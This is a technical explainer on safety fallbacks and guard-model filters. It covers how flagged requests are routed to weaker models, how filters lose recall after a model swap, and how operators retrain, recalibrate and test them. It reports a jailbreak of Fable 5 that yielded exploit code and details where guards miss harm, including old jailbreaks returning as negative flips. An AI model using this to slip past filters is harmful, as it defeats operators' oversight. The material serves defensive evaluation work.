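A fallback changes which model handles a single request or conversation. Anthropic sends some biology and cybersecurity requests from its most capable models to less capable ones, and OpenAI has done the same with cybersecurity requests. The product page for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still describes this arrangement.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the fallback model has its own safety systems, which may also block the request. For biology, Anthropic gives Opus 5 safeguards similar to those of the older Opus 4.8, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has filters similar to Fable 5's. The filters on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning outright, while on Fable 5 such attempts may lead to a fallback to an Opus model.

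After Anthropic's apps switch to the fallback model, the rest of the conversation, including harmless follow-up questions, stays on that older model unless the user switches back. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a similar rule for the API, where programmers can list up to three fallback models to try in order. The API keeps a record of which model answered for about an hour, and may send later requests in that conversation straight to it. Only a block by a safety filter triggers the fallback. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the programmer gets an error.

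The filter can also stop Fable 5 partway through an answer. If the user sees the answer as it is generated, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen. The finished answer then contains text from both models, and testing either model alone may not predict how well a filter will work on it. If the answer arrives all at once, the fallback model starts again from the beginning. An operator who offers both modes needs to test both.

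OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and says that the safeguards suit each model's abilities. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a fast filter scans every conversation with any of the three. Sol and Terra also have a filter that reads their activations and can pause an answer while a separate reasoning model checks it.

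When such a check delays an answer from Sol or Terra, OpenAI may let the user choose to retry the same request on Luna, which doesn't use the extra check. OpenAI says its other safeguards still apply. A request that looked suspicious enough to trigger the extra check can therefore be answered without it. Whether more harm gets through depends on how often Luna answers such requests harmfully and how many of those answers the remaining safeguards catch.

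### How a filter concentrates harmful requests

When a filter forwards the requests it flags to a fallback model, the filter's precision becomes that model's base rate of harmful requests. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, the example filter with 75% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate forwards 75 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. This raises the harmful share from 0.1% on arrival to about 7% at the fallback model.

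To extend the earlier example, suppose the first model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests and the answer filter catches 75% of those answers, while the older model gives harmful answers to 20% and the filter catches 57% of them.

| | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Reaching users |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, requests not flagged | 25 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Older model, flagged requests | 75 | 15 | 6.5 |

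In total, about 6.6 harmful answers reach users per 100,000 requests. With no request filter and the first model answering everything, the figure would be 0.5. If the operator blocked flagged requests without offering a fallback, it would be about 0.1. Under these assumptions, the filter increases the number of harmful answers because it sends the most dangerous requests to the model least likely to refuse them.

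The real effect could be smaller. Flagged requests may be unusually blunt, so the older model might refuse more of them than its average suggests. Many developers also set their filters to flag more than 1% of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* gives Anthropic's early estimate that fewer than 5% of sessions involve a fallback. If a filter forwarded 5% of requests and 0.1% of all requests were harmful, at most 2% of the requests reaching the fallback model would be harmful, even if the filter caught every harmful one.

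Harmless follow-up questions and account-wide checks also lower the share. When OpenAI introduced the fallback from GPT-5.3-Codex, it was in some cases checking accounts rather than single requests, and said it planned to change this.

The concentration of harmful requests also makes live records misleading. In the 7% example, the fallback model's traffic would contain 70 times the original share of harmful requests even if the two models were identical. An operator who compared blocks per thousand answers would conclude that the fallback model was far more dangerous. To compare the models fairly, the operator has to send both the same requests, including a sample of those the filter normally forwards.

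### When a weaker model does less harm

The developers' answer to all this is that a less capable model can do less damage. The calculation above counted every harmful answer equally, but a vague answer about making a virus is much less dangerous than an accurate one. In the example, the fallback leaves users no worse off than having no request filter if the older model's harmful answers do, on average, less than about 6% as much damage as the first model's:

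(0.5 − 0.125) / 6.45 ≈ 0.058

For a biological weapon or a novel cyberattack, that is quite plausible. Most of the danger comes from the rare answer that solves a problem the attacker couldn't solve alone, and a weaker model may never give one. These are also the areas where Anthropic and OpenAI mainly use their safety fallbacks.

The argument fails for tasks that the weaker model can do just as well. In June 2026 Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic then tested could produce the same demonstration, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only routine defensive work and not Fable 5's unusual abilities. That is a good reason to worry less about the incident, but it also means that sending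 this request to a weaker model wouldn't have made the answer any less capable. Anthropic still trained a new filter that stops the technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8, though the filter also causes more false alarms in ordinary coding.

Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks includes how far the result goes beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do. An operator can apply the same criterion to a fallback model by giving it the dangerous tasks the filter is meant to stop and checking whether it can complete them. If it can, the operator shouldn't count its harmful answers as less serious.

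Many everyday harms require hardly any capability. A small model can encourage someone to starve themselves, write a threatening message or produce racist abuse, and its weakness in biology does not make that output less harmful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts about suicide and eating disorders concern harms of this kind. For these harms, a rise from 0.5% to 8.6% means roughly 17 times the damage, so the operator needs a fallback model that reliably refuses such requests or a filter that catches its answers, or else must have no fallback for them.

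## Retraining the filter or choosing another version or size

If tests show that a filter does worse with the replacement model, the operator can keep the filter as it is, correct its verdicts, retrain it or install a different one. None of these options reduces the number of harmful answers the model writes.

| Choice | Data needed | Main cost | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter | Labels from the paired test | The loss itself | Harmful answers that score like harmless ones |
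| Correct its verdicts | Labelled answers, then a few hundred more per repair | Access to the guard's activations | Harm that leaves no trace in those activations |
| Retrain it on the replacement's answers | From a few hundred to 100,000 labelled answers | Computing time and a full retest | Types of harm missing from the new answers |
| Train it on many models' answers | Labelled answers from several models | Collecting and labelling them | Habits that none of those models has |
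| Install another guard | A labelled test set | A new threshold and new errors | A policy that differs from the operator's |

Keeping the filter makes sense if the measured drop in performance is within the test's margin of error, or if AUC has stayed about the same and a new threshold would restore recall. Before retraining or replacing the filter, the operator should read the examples it appears to get wrong. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, a company's report on its own guard model, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) checked 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of the guard and found that only two thirds were genuine. The rest came from wrong labels in the test sets or from differences between the tests' policies and the company's, and retraining on them would have made the guard worse.

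### Correcting the verdicts

A guard model's activations can contain information that isn't reflected in its verdict. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use these activations to estimate which verdicts are wrong, and reverse only those. Their probes read the guard's activations rather than those of the model it protects, so replacing the protected model doesn't change the number of inputs the probes receive.

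Wrong "safe" verdicts miss harm and wrong "unsafe" verdicts block harmless content, so the method uses a separate probe to check each kind of verdict. Each probe reads the guard's activations at the moment of the verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. After calibration, the method reverses any verdict whose probability of being correct is below one half. In all 60 paired comparisons, two probes agreed with the operator's policy more often than a single shared probe did.

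Sandoval and Topcu wrote a policy and had GPT-5-Nano use it to label two public collections of requests and answers, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. The table compares three guards before and after correction. "Agreement" is the share of a guard's verdicts that match those labels.

| Guard and collection | Agreement | Missed harm recovered | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
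| WildGuard, SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

The third column overstates the gain in recall, because the method also lets through some harmful answers that the guard had correctly blocked. In a later test with Llama Guard 3, the probes raised recall only from 76.3% to 78.6%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%.

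The correction also depends on the quality of its labels. Agreement with the collections' human labels, rather than GPT-5-Nano's, rose in four of the six cases and fell in two. The larger fall was WildGuard's on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%.

An operator who uses a guard through an API usually can't see its activations. Probes on Llama Guard 3's activations caught 70% of the harm it missed on SafeRLHF, while probes that read only its confidence score caught 22%. The guard's confidence score was often high when it missed something.

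Sandoval and Topcu then simulated changing traffic. They gradually added one type of harm that the probes hadn't been trained on, waited for a monitor to raise an alarm, and refitted the probes on 300 newly labelled answers at a time. Within four attempts, 79 of 100 simulated episodes ended in a successful repair, which took a median of 600 labels, including those for the final check. But a repair counted as successful if it kept recall and the false-alarm rate within 5 points of their earlier values, and refitting improved recall in only 44 of the 79.

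These experiments changed the policy and the mix of topics but not the model that wrote the answers. A new model could change the wording of answers on every topic, including those the probes were trained on. An operator could refit the probes in the same way on a few hundred of the new model's answers, but nobody has reported how well that works.

### Retraining on the replacement's answers

Correcting verdicts doesn't change the guard's weights, so the correction can use only what the guard already represents, whereas retraining can add to it. In one episode that the probes had failed to repair, Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 labelled answers. Its recall rose from 76.3% to 82.5%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%.

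Lenin and colleagues retrained a guard on a much larger scale. The guard has 0.8 billion parameters and scores each token of an answer as the model writes it. After training on 478,532 answers, its scores still depended mostly on the request. Given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, it classified both correctly for only 13.9% of the pairs. They wrote 106,043 new answers aimed at these errors and trained a copy of the guard on them, which took 62 minutes on two H100 processors. The final guard's average F1 on six test sets was 83.6, up from 72.8, and it raised 912 false alarms instead of 1,465. Some of the errors they targeted came from those same six test sets, so the gain on other answers is probably smaller.

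Several of their earlier attempts went wrong. In one round, the copy trained only on corrective answers scored 69.1, and a guard trained from scratch on the old and new answers together scored 70.7, both below the original. They solved this by averaging the two guards' weights:

final weights = ½ × original weights + ½ × corrected weights

In another attempt, they relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began classifying whole topics as safe.

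Lenin and colleagues also tried taking the safe and unsafe answers in each pair from different models. The guard's score on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 on the six test sets rose by only 0.16 points. They think the guard had partly learned to recognise which model wrote each answer.

After switching models, an operator can easily end up retraining the filter on harmless answers from one model and harmful answers from another. A well-behaved new model produces many harmless answers but few harmful ones, so the operator may take the harmful ones from a helpful-only model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. The filter could then learn to pass anything that sounds like the new model, even if it is harmful.

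An operator who has the replacement's weights can edit out its tendency to refuse and have the edited version write both kinds of answer. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of editing to collect test answers, putting the same requests to Qwen3-8B, the small Gemma-4-E4B, and a version of each with its refusals suppressed. The editing may also change how the model writes, so the operator should still test the filter on the unedited replacement.

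### Training on answers from many models

An operator who expects to change models often may prefer a guard that doesn't depend on any one of them. WildGuard, which was trained on many models' answers, was among the steadiest guards in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, but that evidence is weak because of differences in base rate. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) tested the approach more directly by varying the number of models while keeping the rest of the training the same.

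StreamGuard, a moderation filter, reads an unfinished answer and predicts how harmful the rest is likely to be. To make the training data, its developers cut answers off partway and had four models (two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) write four continuations of each one. Qwen3Guard scored every finished answer from 0 to 1, and the training target was the average of the 16 scores. If 12 continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75.

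The guard's average F1 on answers was 81.9 when it was trained on continuations from all four models, 80.9 with Llama 3 8B alone, and 80.4 with Qwen2.5 7B alone. Using all four added only 1 to 1.5 points, less than most of the gains that Liang and Liao got from fitting adapters to single models. Kavumba and colleagues didn't test whether the gain is larger on answers from a model outside the training mix, the case that matters most after a model swap.

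An operator can use the same targets to train guards built on other models, because each target is attached to a piece of text rather than to one tokenizer's token IDs. This helps if the operator needs a smaller guard, for example to run on a phone beside a smaller model. The table gives results for guards of several families and sizes. The last two columns show results on a test set containing only harmful answers and on XSTest's harmless answers to alarming requests.

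| Guard built on | F1 on answers | Harmful answers missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 81.9 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 3B | 81.0 | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 1B | 80.2 | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 81.3 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 0.3B | 75.3 | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80.1 | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 79.4 | 4.7% | 7.2% |

The smallest guard missed about as many harmful answers as the largest but blocked more than twice as many harmless ones.

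### Newer versions of a guard

A newer version of the same guard can be worse at things the old version did well. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on a collection also called GuardSet-X. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 published policies and had language models with weak safety training write texts that broke each rule. They then produced a harmless text on the same subject for each harmful one. The collection tests which kinds of harm a guard recognises and does not compare models' answers.

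On rules for Instagram, the average F1 of Meta's Llama Guard rose from 0.294 in version 1 to 0.605 in version 4. Most of the improvement was in less common categories, such as misinformation, which rose from 0.045 to 0.692. Hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4. Other fields varied more (F1 × 100):

| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 (8B) | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
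| Social media messaging | 33.1 | 49.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| EU AI Act | 13.0 | 47.8 | 37.0 | 5.3 |
| GDPR (EU privacy law) | 16.1 | 64.4 | 32.7 | 6.0 |
| Finance | 23.7 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Law | 11.8 | 62.2 | 44.2 | 56.6 |
| Code generation | 28.3 | 51.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 61.9 | 88.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 |

Version 4 improved on version 3 in most fields but caught almost none of the harmful texts under the two European laws. Version 2 beat both later versions in six of these seven fields, though in finance and law it did so by flagging nearly everything. If half the texts in each field are harmful, version 2's F1 and recall imply false-alarm rates of roughly 70% in finance and 90% in law.

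Version 4 also did slightly worse than version 3 on models' answers. Wu and colleagues report F1 scores of 62.9 for version 4 and 66.0 for version 3, and Lenin and colleagues compiled scores of 68.9 and 70.5 from six English test sets.

An average can hide this kind of loss. Suppose the old guard judges 900 of 1,000 answers correctly and the new one 920. The new guard may have fixed 50 errors and made 30 new ones, and users will notice the 30. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls these new errors negative flips and measures them as a share of all items:

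negative flip rate = (items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / all items

The rate here is 3%. In malware detection, a negative flip can let an old virus back in, and attackers reuse old viruses. Old jailbreaks could get past a moderation filter again in the same way.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories. The paper studied image classifiers, but its finding is consistent with Llama Guard getting slightly worse on hate speech as its coverage widened. Checking only the items the old version was unsure about would probably miss some flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six language model updates on general tasks and found that the old model's low confidence didn't fully explain the flips.

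### Larger and smaller guards

Kang and colleagues also conclude that larger guards are not always better. Llama Guard 3 scored an average F1 of 0.485 at 1B and 0.423 at 8B. IBM's Granite Guardian scored 0.774 at 3B and 0.749 at 5B.

The comparison between the 1B and 8B Llama Guard models is misleading. In all 12 columns of the results, the 1B model's F1 and recall imply a precision of 48% to 50%. About half the texts in the collection are harmful, so a guard that flagged texts at random would have about the same precision. The 8B model's precision on social media messages was about 80%, and its F1 was lower on average because it flagged far fewer texts in some fields.

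The smaller Granite Guardian caught more harmful text than the larger one, but it also blocked more harmless text. On social media messages, its recall was 82%, against 66% for the larger model, and the implied false-alarm rates are about 48% and 23%, respectively. Because few messages in real traffic are harmful, many operators would prefer the larger model.

Larger guards usually did better on models' answers than smaller guards from the same family. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards on 5,000 answers from their four models, and three language models set the labels by majority vote. The last column gives the averages that Lenin and colleagues compiled.

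| Guard | Size | F1, Wu and colleagues | F1, six English test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 51.0 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 66.0 | 70.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 50.4 | – |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 57.9 | 62.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | – | 65.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 83.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 83.6 | 83.6 |

The guard's family mattered more than its size. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 15 points above the 8B Llama Guard 3 on the same answers and only about 2 points below the 8B Qwen3Guard. So a smaller model doesn't need a large guard, though the operator should check the small guard for false alarms.

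Size also made little difference to gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard that reads the operator's written policy each time it judges a text. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), multi-policy accuracy was 46.3% for the 120B version and 43.6% for the 20B version. Those figures are low because the guard had to judge each text correctly under every one of several policies. A guard that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵). On OpenAI's public moderation test, both versions had an F1 of 82.9%.

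This kind of guard suits an operator whose rules have changed, because rewriting the policy needs no training data. But the guard is slow and needs a lot of computing power, and OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

### Matching the repair to the failure

If the filter misses familiar kinds of harm because the replacement model words them differently, it is best to retrain the filter on both safe and unsafe answers from that model. Correcting the filter's verdicts takes less work when the operator hosts the filter and has only a few hundred labeled answers. If the rules change, the operator should correct the verdicts or use a filter that takes a written policy as input. If the filter lacks a whole category of harm, another filter may already cover it, but the operator should check the old categories for negative flips, which are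 cases the old filter judged correctly and the new one gets wrong.

An operator who changes the model and the filter at the same time can't tell which change caused a regression. In the earlier example, the first model gave harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the older model gave them to 200. Suppose a new filter catches 60% of the first model's harmful answers and 80% of the older model's. The table shows how many reach users.

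| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 5 | 8 |
| Older model | 86 | 40 |

An operator who changed the model and the filter together would see harmful answers rise from 5 to 40. If the operator blamed the new filter and restored the old one, the number would rise to 86. The full table shows that the new filter more than halves the harmful answers from the older model, but that the operator should not keep it after switching back to the first model.

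Completing the table takes little extra work. The paired test has already produced labelled answers from both models, so the operator only has to run each filter on them. Sandoval and Topcu made a similar comparison, testing the old and fine-tuned guards with and without probes. On a larger test set, the old guard with refitted probes met the standard after all, so the fine-tuning may not have been necessary.

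An activation probe built for the old model may not run on the replacement, so the operator may be unable to compare the old probe's results on both models. The operator can instead run the same text filter on both models' answers. If the text filter's recall holds steady but the new probe's recall is lower than the old probe's was, the problem is more likely in the new probe than in the replacement's answers.

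## Setting the threshold and approving the switch

If a filter misses more harm with the replacement model, it may need only a new threshold or it may need retraining, depending on how its scores changed.

### Two ways to lose the same recall

Suppose a filter's scores for harmless answers form a bell curve centred at 0 and its scores for harmful answers form one centred at 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The filter blocks anything above a threshold of 2.326. If m₀ is the harmless centre, m₁ the harmful centre and t the threshold, then:

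false-alarm rate = Φ(m₀ − t)

recall = Φ(m₁ − t)

AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √2)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function. With the first model, the filter has a 1% false-alarm rate, 75% recall and an AUC of 0.983.

A replacement could lower every score by 0.5, or it could lower only the harmful ones, perhaps because its harmful answers are vaguer.

| | First model | All scores fall by 0.5 | Only harmful scores fall by 0.5 |
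|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 2.326 | 75% | 57% | 57% |
| False-alarm rate at 2.326 | 1% | 0.24% | 1% |
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.96 |
| Recall at 1.826 | 88% | 75% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate at 1.826 | 3.4% | 1% | 3.4% |

If all scores fall together, lowering the threshold by the same 0.5 restores both error rates exactly. If only the harmful scores fall, the same change restores recall but more than triples the false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the filter would block about 3,390 harmless answers in every 100,000, up from 999. The two groups of scores now overlap more, and no threshold can separate them as well as before. That is why this kind of drop calls for retraining or a different filter. (For a very dangerous type of harm, an operator might accept the extra false alarms in the meantime.)

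Measured recall is 57% in both cases, so the operator has to look at the harmless answers to tell the cases apart. Comparing false-alarm rates requires about 1,650 harmless answers per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.24%. Comparing the average scores of harmless answers requires only about 63 per model. If the average score has dropped as much for harmless answers as for harmful ones, a new threshold should work.

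Choosing the new threshold takes more data, because the threshold depends on the few harmless answers with the highest scores. If 10 of 1,000 harmless answers score above the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If 100 of 10,000 do, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

Real scores rarely move this neatly. The probes that Tsatsos moved between models probably had a mostly shared shift, but a filter can have a shared shift on most topics and a harmful-only drop on another, so the operator should make the comparison separately for each type of harm.

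### Recalibrating the scores

An operator may also want to correct the filter's stated confidence, for example because human reviewers see every answer that scores between 60% and 90%. The usual method is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made popular. Let z be the log-odds of "unsafe", the number that σ turns into a probability. Temperature scaling divides it by a positive number T:

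p(unsafe) = σ(z / T)

A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. The operator picks the T that best fits a set of labelled examples.

Dividing z by a temperature T can't change a verdict at the 50% threshold. The probability is above 50% exactly when z / T is positive, and dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. Suppose a harmful answer had z = 0.3 with the first model and a shared drop of 0.5 takes it to −0.2. The filter will now pass it at any temperature.

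At other thresholds, verdicts can change, but only in ways that moving the threshold could also change them. An answer with z = 2 scores 88%, so a filter with an 80% threshold blocks it. With T = 2, the same answer scores 73% and gets through. Lowering the threshold to 67% would restore all the original verdicts, because the scores stay in the same order.

Correcting a shared drop at the 50% line requires an offset, such as b in Platt scaling, p = σ(az + b). Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, whereas temperature scaling fits only T. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear method of this kind that always leaves the predicted label unchanged. They also warn that if the test set is small, the filter may make no mistakes on the labelled examples. The best-fitting T is then zero, which makes the filter completely confident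 in every prediction. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

Two other methods need no labels. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced contextual calibration, which measures a model's bias by giving it an input with no content. In one example, GPT-3 classified text as positive or negative, and it rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. The method divides each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input and picks the label with the larger result. With two labels, this moves the cut-off from 50% to the content-free input's score, here 61.8%. Such a shift can greatly affect accuracy. With another prompt, the best cut-off was 68%, which would have given 94% accuracy.

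Batch calibration (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's average score over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs instead of its score on an empty input. With two labels, that average becomes the cut-off.

Liu and colleagues tried all three methods on their guard models. The table gives the average calibration error, in percentage points, calculated from their results for each guard.

| | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
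|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests (6 guards) | 21.1 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| Requests, without WildGuard | 22.4 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 26.5 |
| Jailbreak requests (6 guards) | 50.8 | 49.1 | 43.9 | 54.2 |
| Answers (9 guards) | 21.3 | 19.8 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Answers to jailbreaks (9 guards) | 20.3 | 18.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 |

Temperature scaling helped more on answers, where it lowered the error of eight of the nine guards. Contextual calibration helped more on requests, where it lowered the error of every guard except WildGuard. Neither came close to solving the problem, since every average in the table is still above 17 points.

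Contextual calibration's gains on requests also depend on what the test sets contain. WildGuard rated an empty request 99.5% safe, so the method made it flag any request it gave more than a 0.5% chance of being unsafe. On a test containing only harmful requests, WildGuard's error fell from 4.4 to 0.2 points. On OpenAI's moderation test, where about 69% of requests are harmless, its error rose from 33.8 to 58.7 points. Aegis-Guard-Defensive rated the empty request only 29.4% safe, so the method made it more lenient, and its error rose on the first test and fell on the second.

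The method assumes that an empty input should score 50%. That is reasonable for deciding whether a film review is positive, but an empty request is harmless, and a good filter should score it that way. Checking answers is harder still, because the guard reads both the request and the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that empty inputs can mislead a model when it has to compare texts. For instance, if the question and the sentence are both "N/A", the model may treat the match as meaningful.

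Contextual calibration can't adjust for a model swap, because it bases its correction on an empty input, which is the same whichever model is behind the filter. Batch calibration does take the replacement's answers into account, but it can move the cut-off in the wrong direction. If the replacement gives more harmful answers, the average score rises, and the cut-off rises with it.

Temperature scaling works best when the labelled examples resemble the text the filter will judge. Liu and colleagues first tuned T on XSTest, which contains only requests, and Llama Guard 3's error on WildGuardMix's answers rose from 11.1 to 13.0 points. Tuning T on just 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data instead lowered the error to 8.6.

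A single temperature also did little to reduce the differences between the models that wrote the answers. Across the ten models, WildGuard's error ranged from 9.2 to 37.3 points before scaling and from 6.7 to 34.6 after. Some of that range is chance, since the groups of answers were small. An operator who needs reliable confidence figures should therefore fit the temperature to labelled answers from the replacement model. If the operator only needs to block or pass answers, they can skip this step and set the threshold directly.

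### How many answers the test needs

To compare recall on two models, the operator needs roughly this many harmful answers from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two recalls. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 75% to 57%:

n = 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.2451) / 0.0324 ≈ 105

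The number of requests depends on how often the model answers harmfully.

| Recall falls from 75% to | Harmful answers per model | Requests if 2% draw harm | Requests if 20% draw harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 105 | 5,250 | 525 |
| 65% | 326 | 16,300 | 1,630 |
| 70% | 1,248 | 62,400 | 6,240 |

The first model takes more requests to test because it rarely gives harmful answers. The operator can reduce that number by collecting more harmful answers from the replacement. If the replacement supplies ten times as many, 52 from the first model are enough, which takes about 2,600 requests instead of 5,250. The operator can also count harmful answers from the first model's launch test if the labelling rule hasn't changed.

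Published comparisons are small by this measure. Liu and colleagues compared ten groups of at most 69 answers each, including harmless ones, so no group was large enough to reliably detect even the fall to 57%.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the filter works equally well on both models. If the filter caught 75% of 105 harmful answers from each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 12 percentage points worse to 12 points better. The operator should decide before testing how large a loss is acceptable, and approve the switch only if the worst loss in the interval is no larger than that.

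Sandoval and Topcu allowed their repaired probes a 5-point loss of recall, but each check used only 300 labelled items, so the standard error of recall was 3 to 7 points. At 5 points, such a check would reject about one in six filters that hadn't got worse and accept about one in six whose true recall had fallen by 10 points.

For the most dangerous types of harm, the operator may want to see no misses at all. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n harmful answers is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

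m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the filter misses none of 300 harmful answers, its miss rate is probably below 1%. A single miss raises that upper limit to about 1.6%. All 300 answers have to be of the type in question, and they should be responses to different requests, because 300 variations on one jailbreak are closer to one test than to 300.

### New misses behind an unchanged average

Changing the model can cause negative flips just as changing the filter can, and an operator who looks only at averages will miss them even in a large test. Suppose 100 requests draw harmful answers from both models, and the filter catches 75 from each. The catch rate is the same, but the filter may miss the new model's answers to some requests where it caught the old model's.

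| | Caught with replacement | Missed with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Caught with first model | 60 | 15 |
| Missed with first model | 15 | 10 |

Recall is 75% before and after the switch, yet there are 15 negative flips, and the same totals allow any number from 0 to 25. If the 15 new misses all concern suicide and the 15 new catches all concern spam, the switch has done damage that overall recall doesn't show.

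The term "negative flip" comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which studied updates to image classifiers. It compared two networks that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. Each was right on 78.3% of images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one network with the other would produce negative flips on about 5.2% of images with no change in accuracy.

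*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem across a standard set of language tasks. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that changing only the random seed caused negative flips on at least 1.55% of items. In some updates, about three in ten of the new model's errors were ones the old model hadn't made, and the share of negative flips could exceed the gain in accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to updates that make a model less resistant to attacks, so the test set should keep the old jailbreaks.

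The rate given earlier divides by all items and comes to 15% in this example. A later paper, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divides by the items the old version got right, which gives 15 out of 75, or 20%. The same study looked for an easily computed signal that would predict flips. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while measures comparing the two versions' probabilities more often helped on harder mathematics and code. No signal worked best on every task, so an operator has to find the flips by comparing results item by item.

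Some flips happen by chance, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. Running the first model twice on the same requests shows how many flips to expect without a switch. The operator can then read the new misses and check whether they cluster in one type of harm.

An operator who retrains the filter can also train it to avoid flips. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on items the old model had got right. In one test this cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed at about 30%. An operator can apply a similar limit when choosing a threshold. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a system that learns when to decline a question, and its cut-off is chosen by checking how many previously correct answers would be lost.

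### After launch

Labelling is slow, so it is tempting to monitor the filter by how much it blocks. But the block rate combines three quantities:

block rate = πr + (1 − π)a

The base rate π, the recall r and the false-alarm rate a can all change while their combination stays about the same. The table applies the two-curve example to 100,000 answers, keeping the threshold at 2.326.

| | Harmful answers | Blocked | Harmful answers missed |
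|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100 | 1,074 | 25 |
| All scores fall | 100 | 292 | 43 |
| Only harmful scores fall | 100 | 1,056 | 43 |
| Only harmful scores fall, more harmful answers | 1,000 | 1,559 | 431 |

The block rate shows the shared drop, which a new threshold can fix, but not the harmful-only drop, because 18 fewer blocks is well within the normal variation for a total of about 1,000. In the last row, 17 times as many harmful answers get through even though the filter blocks more than before.

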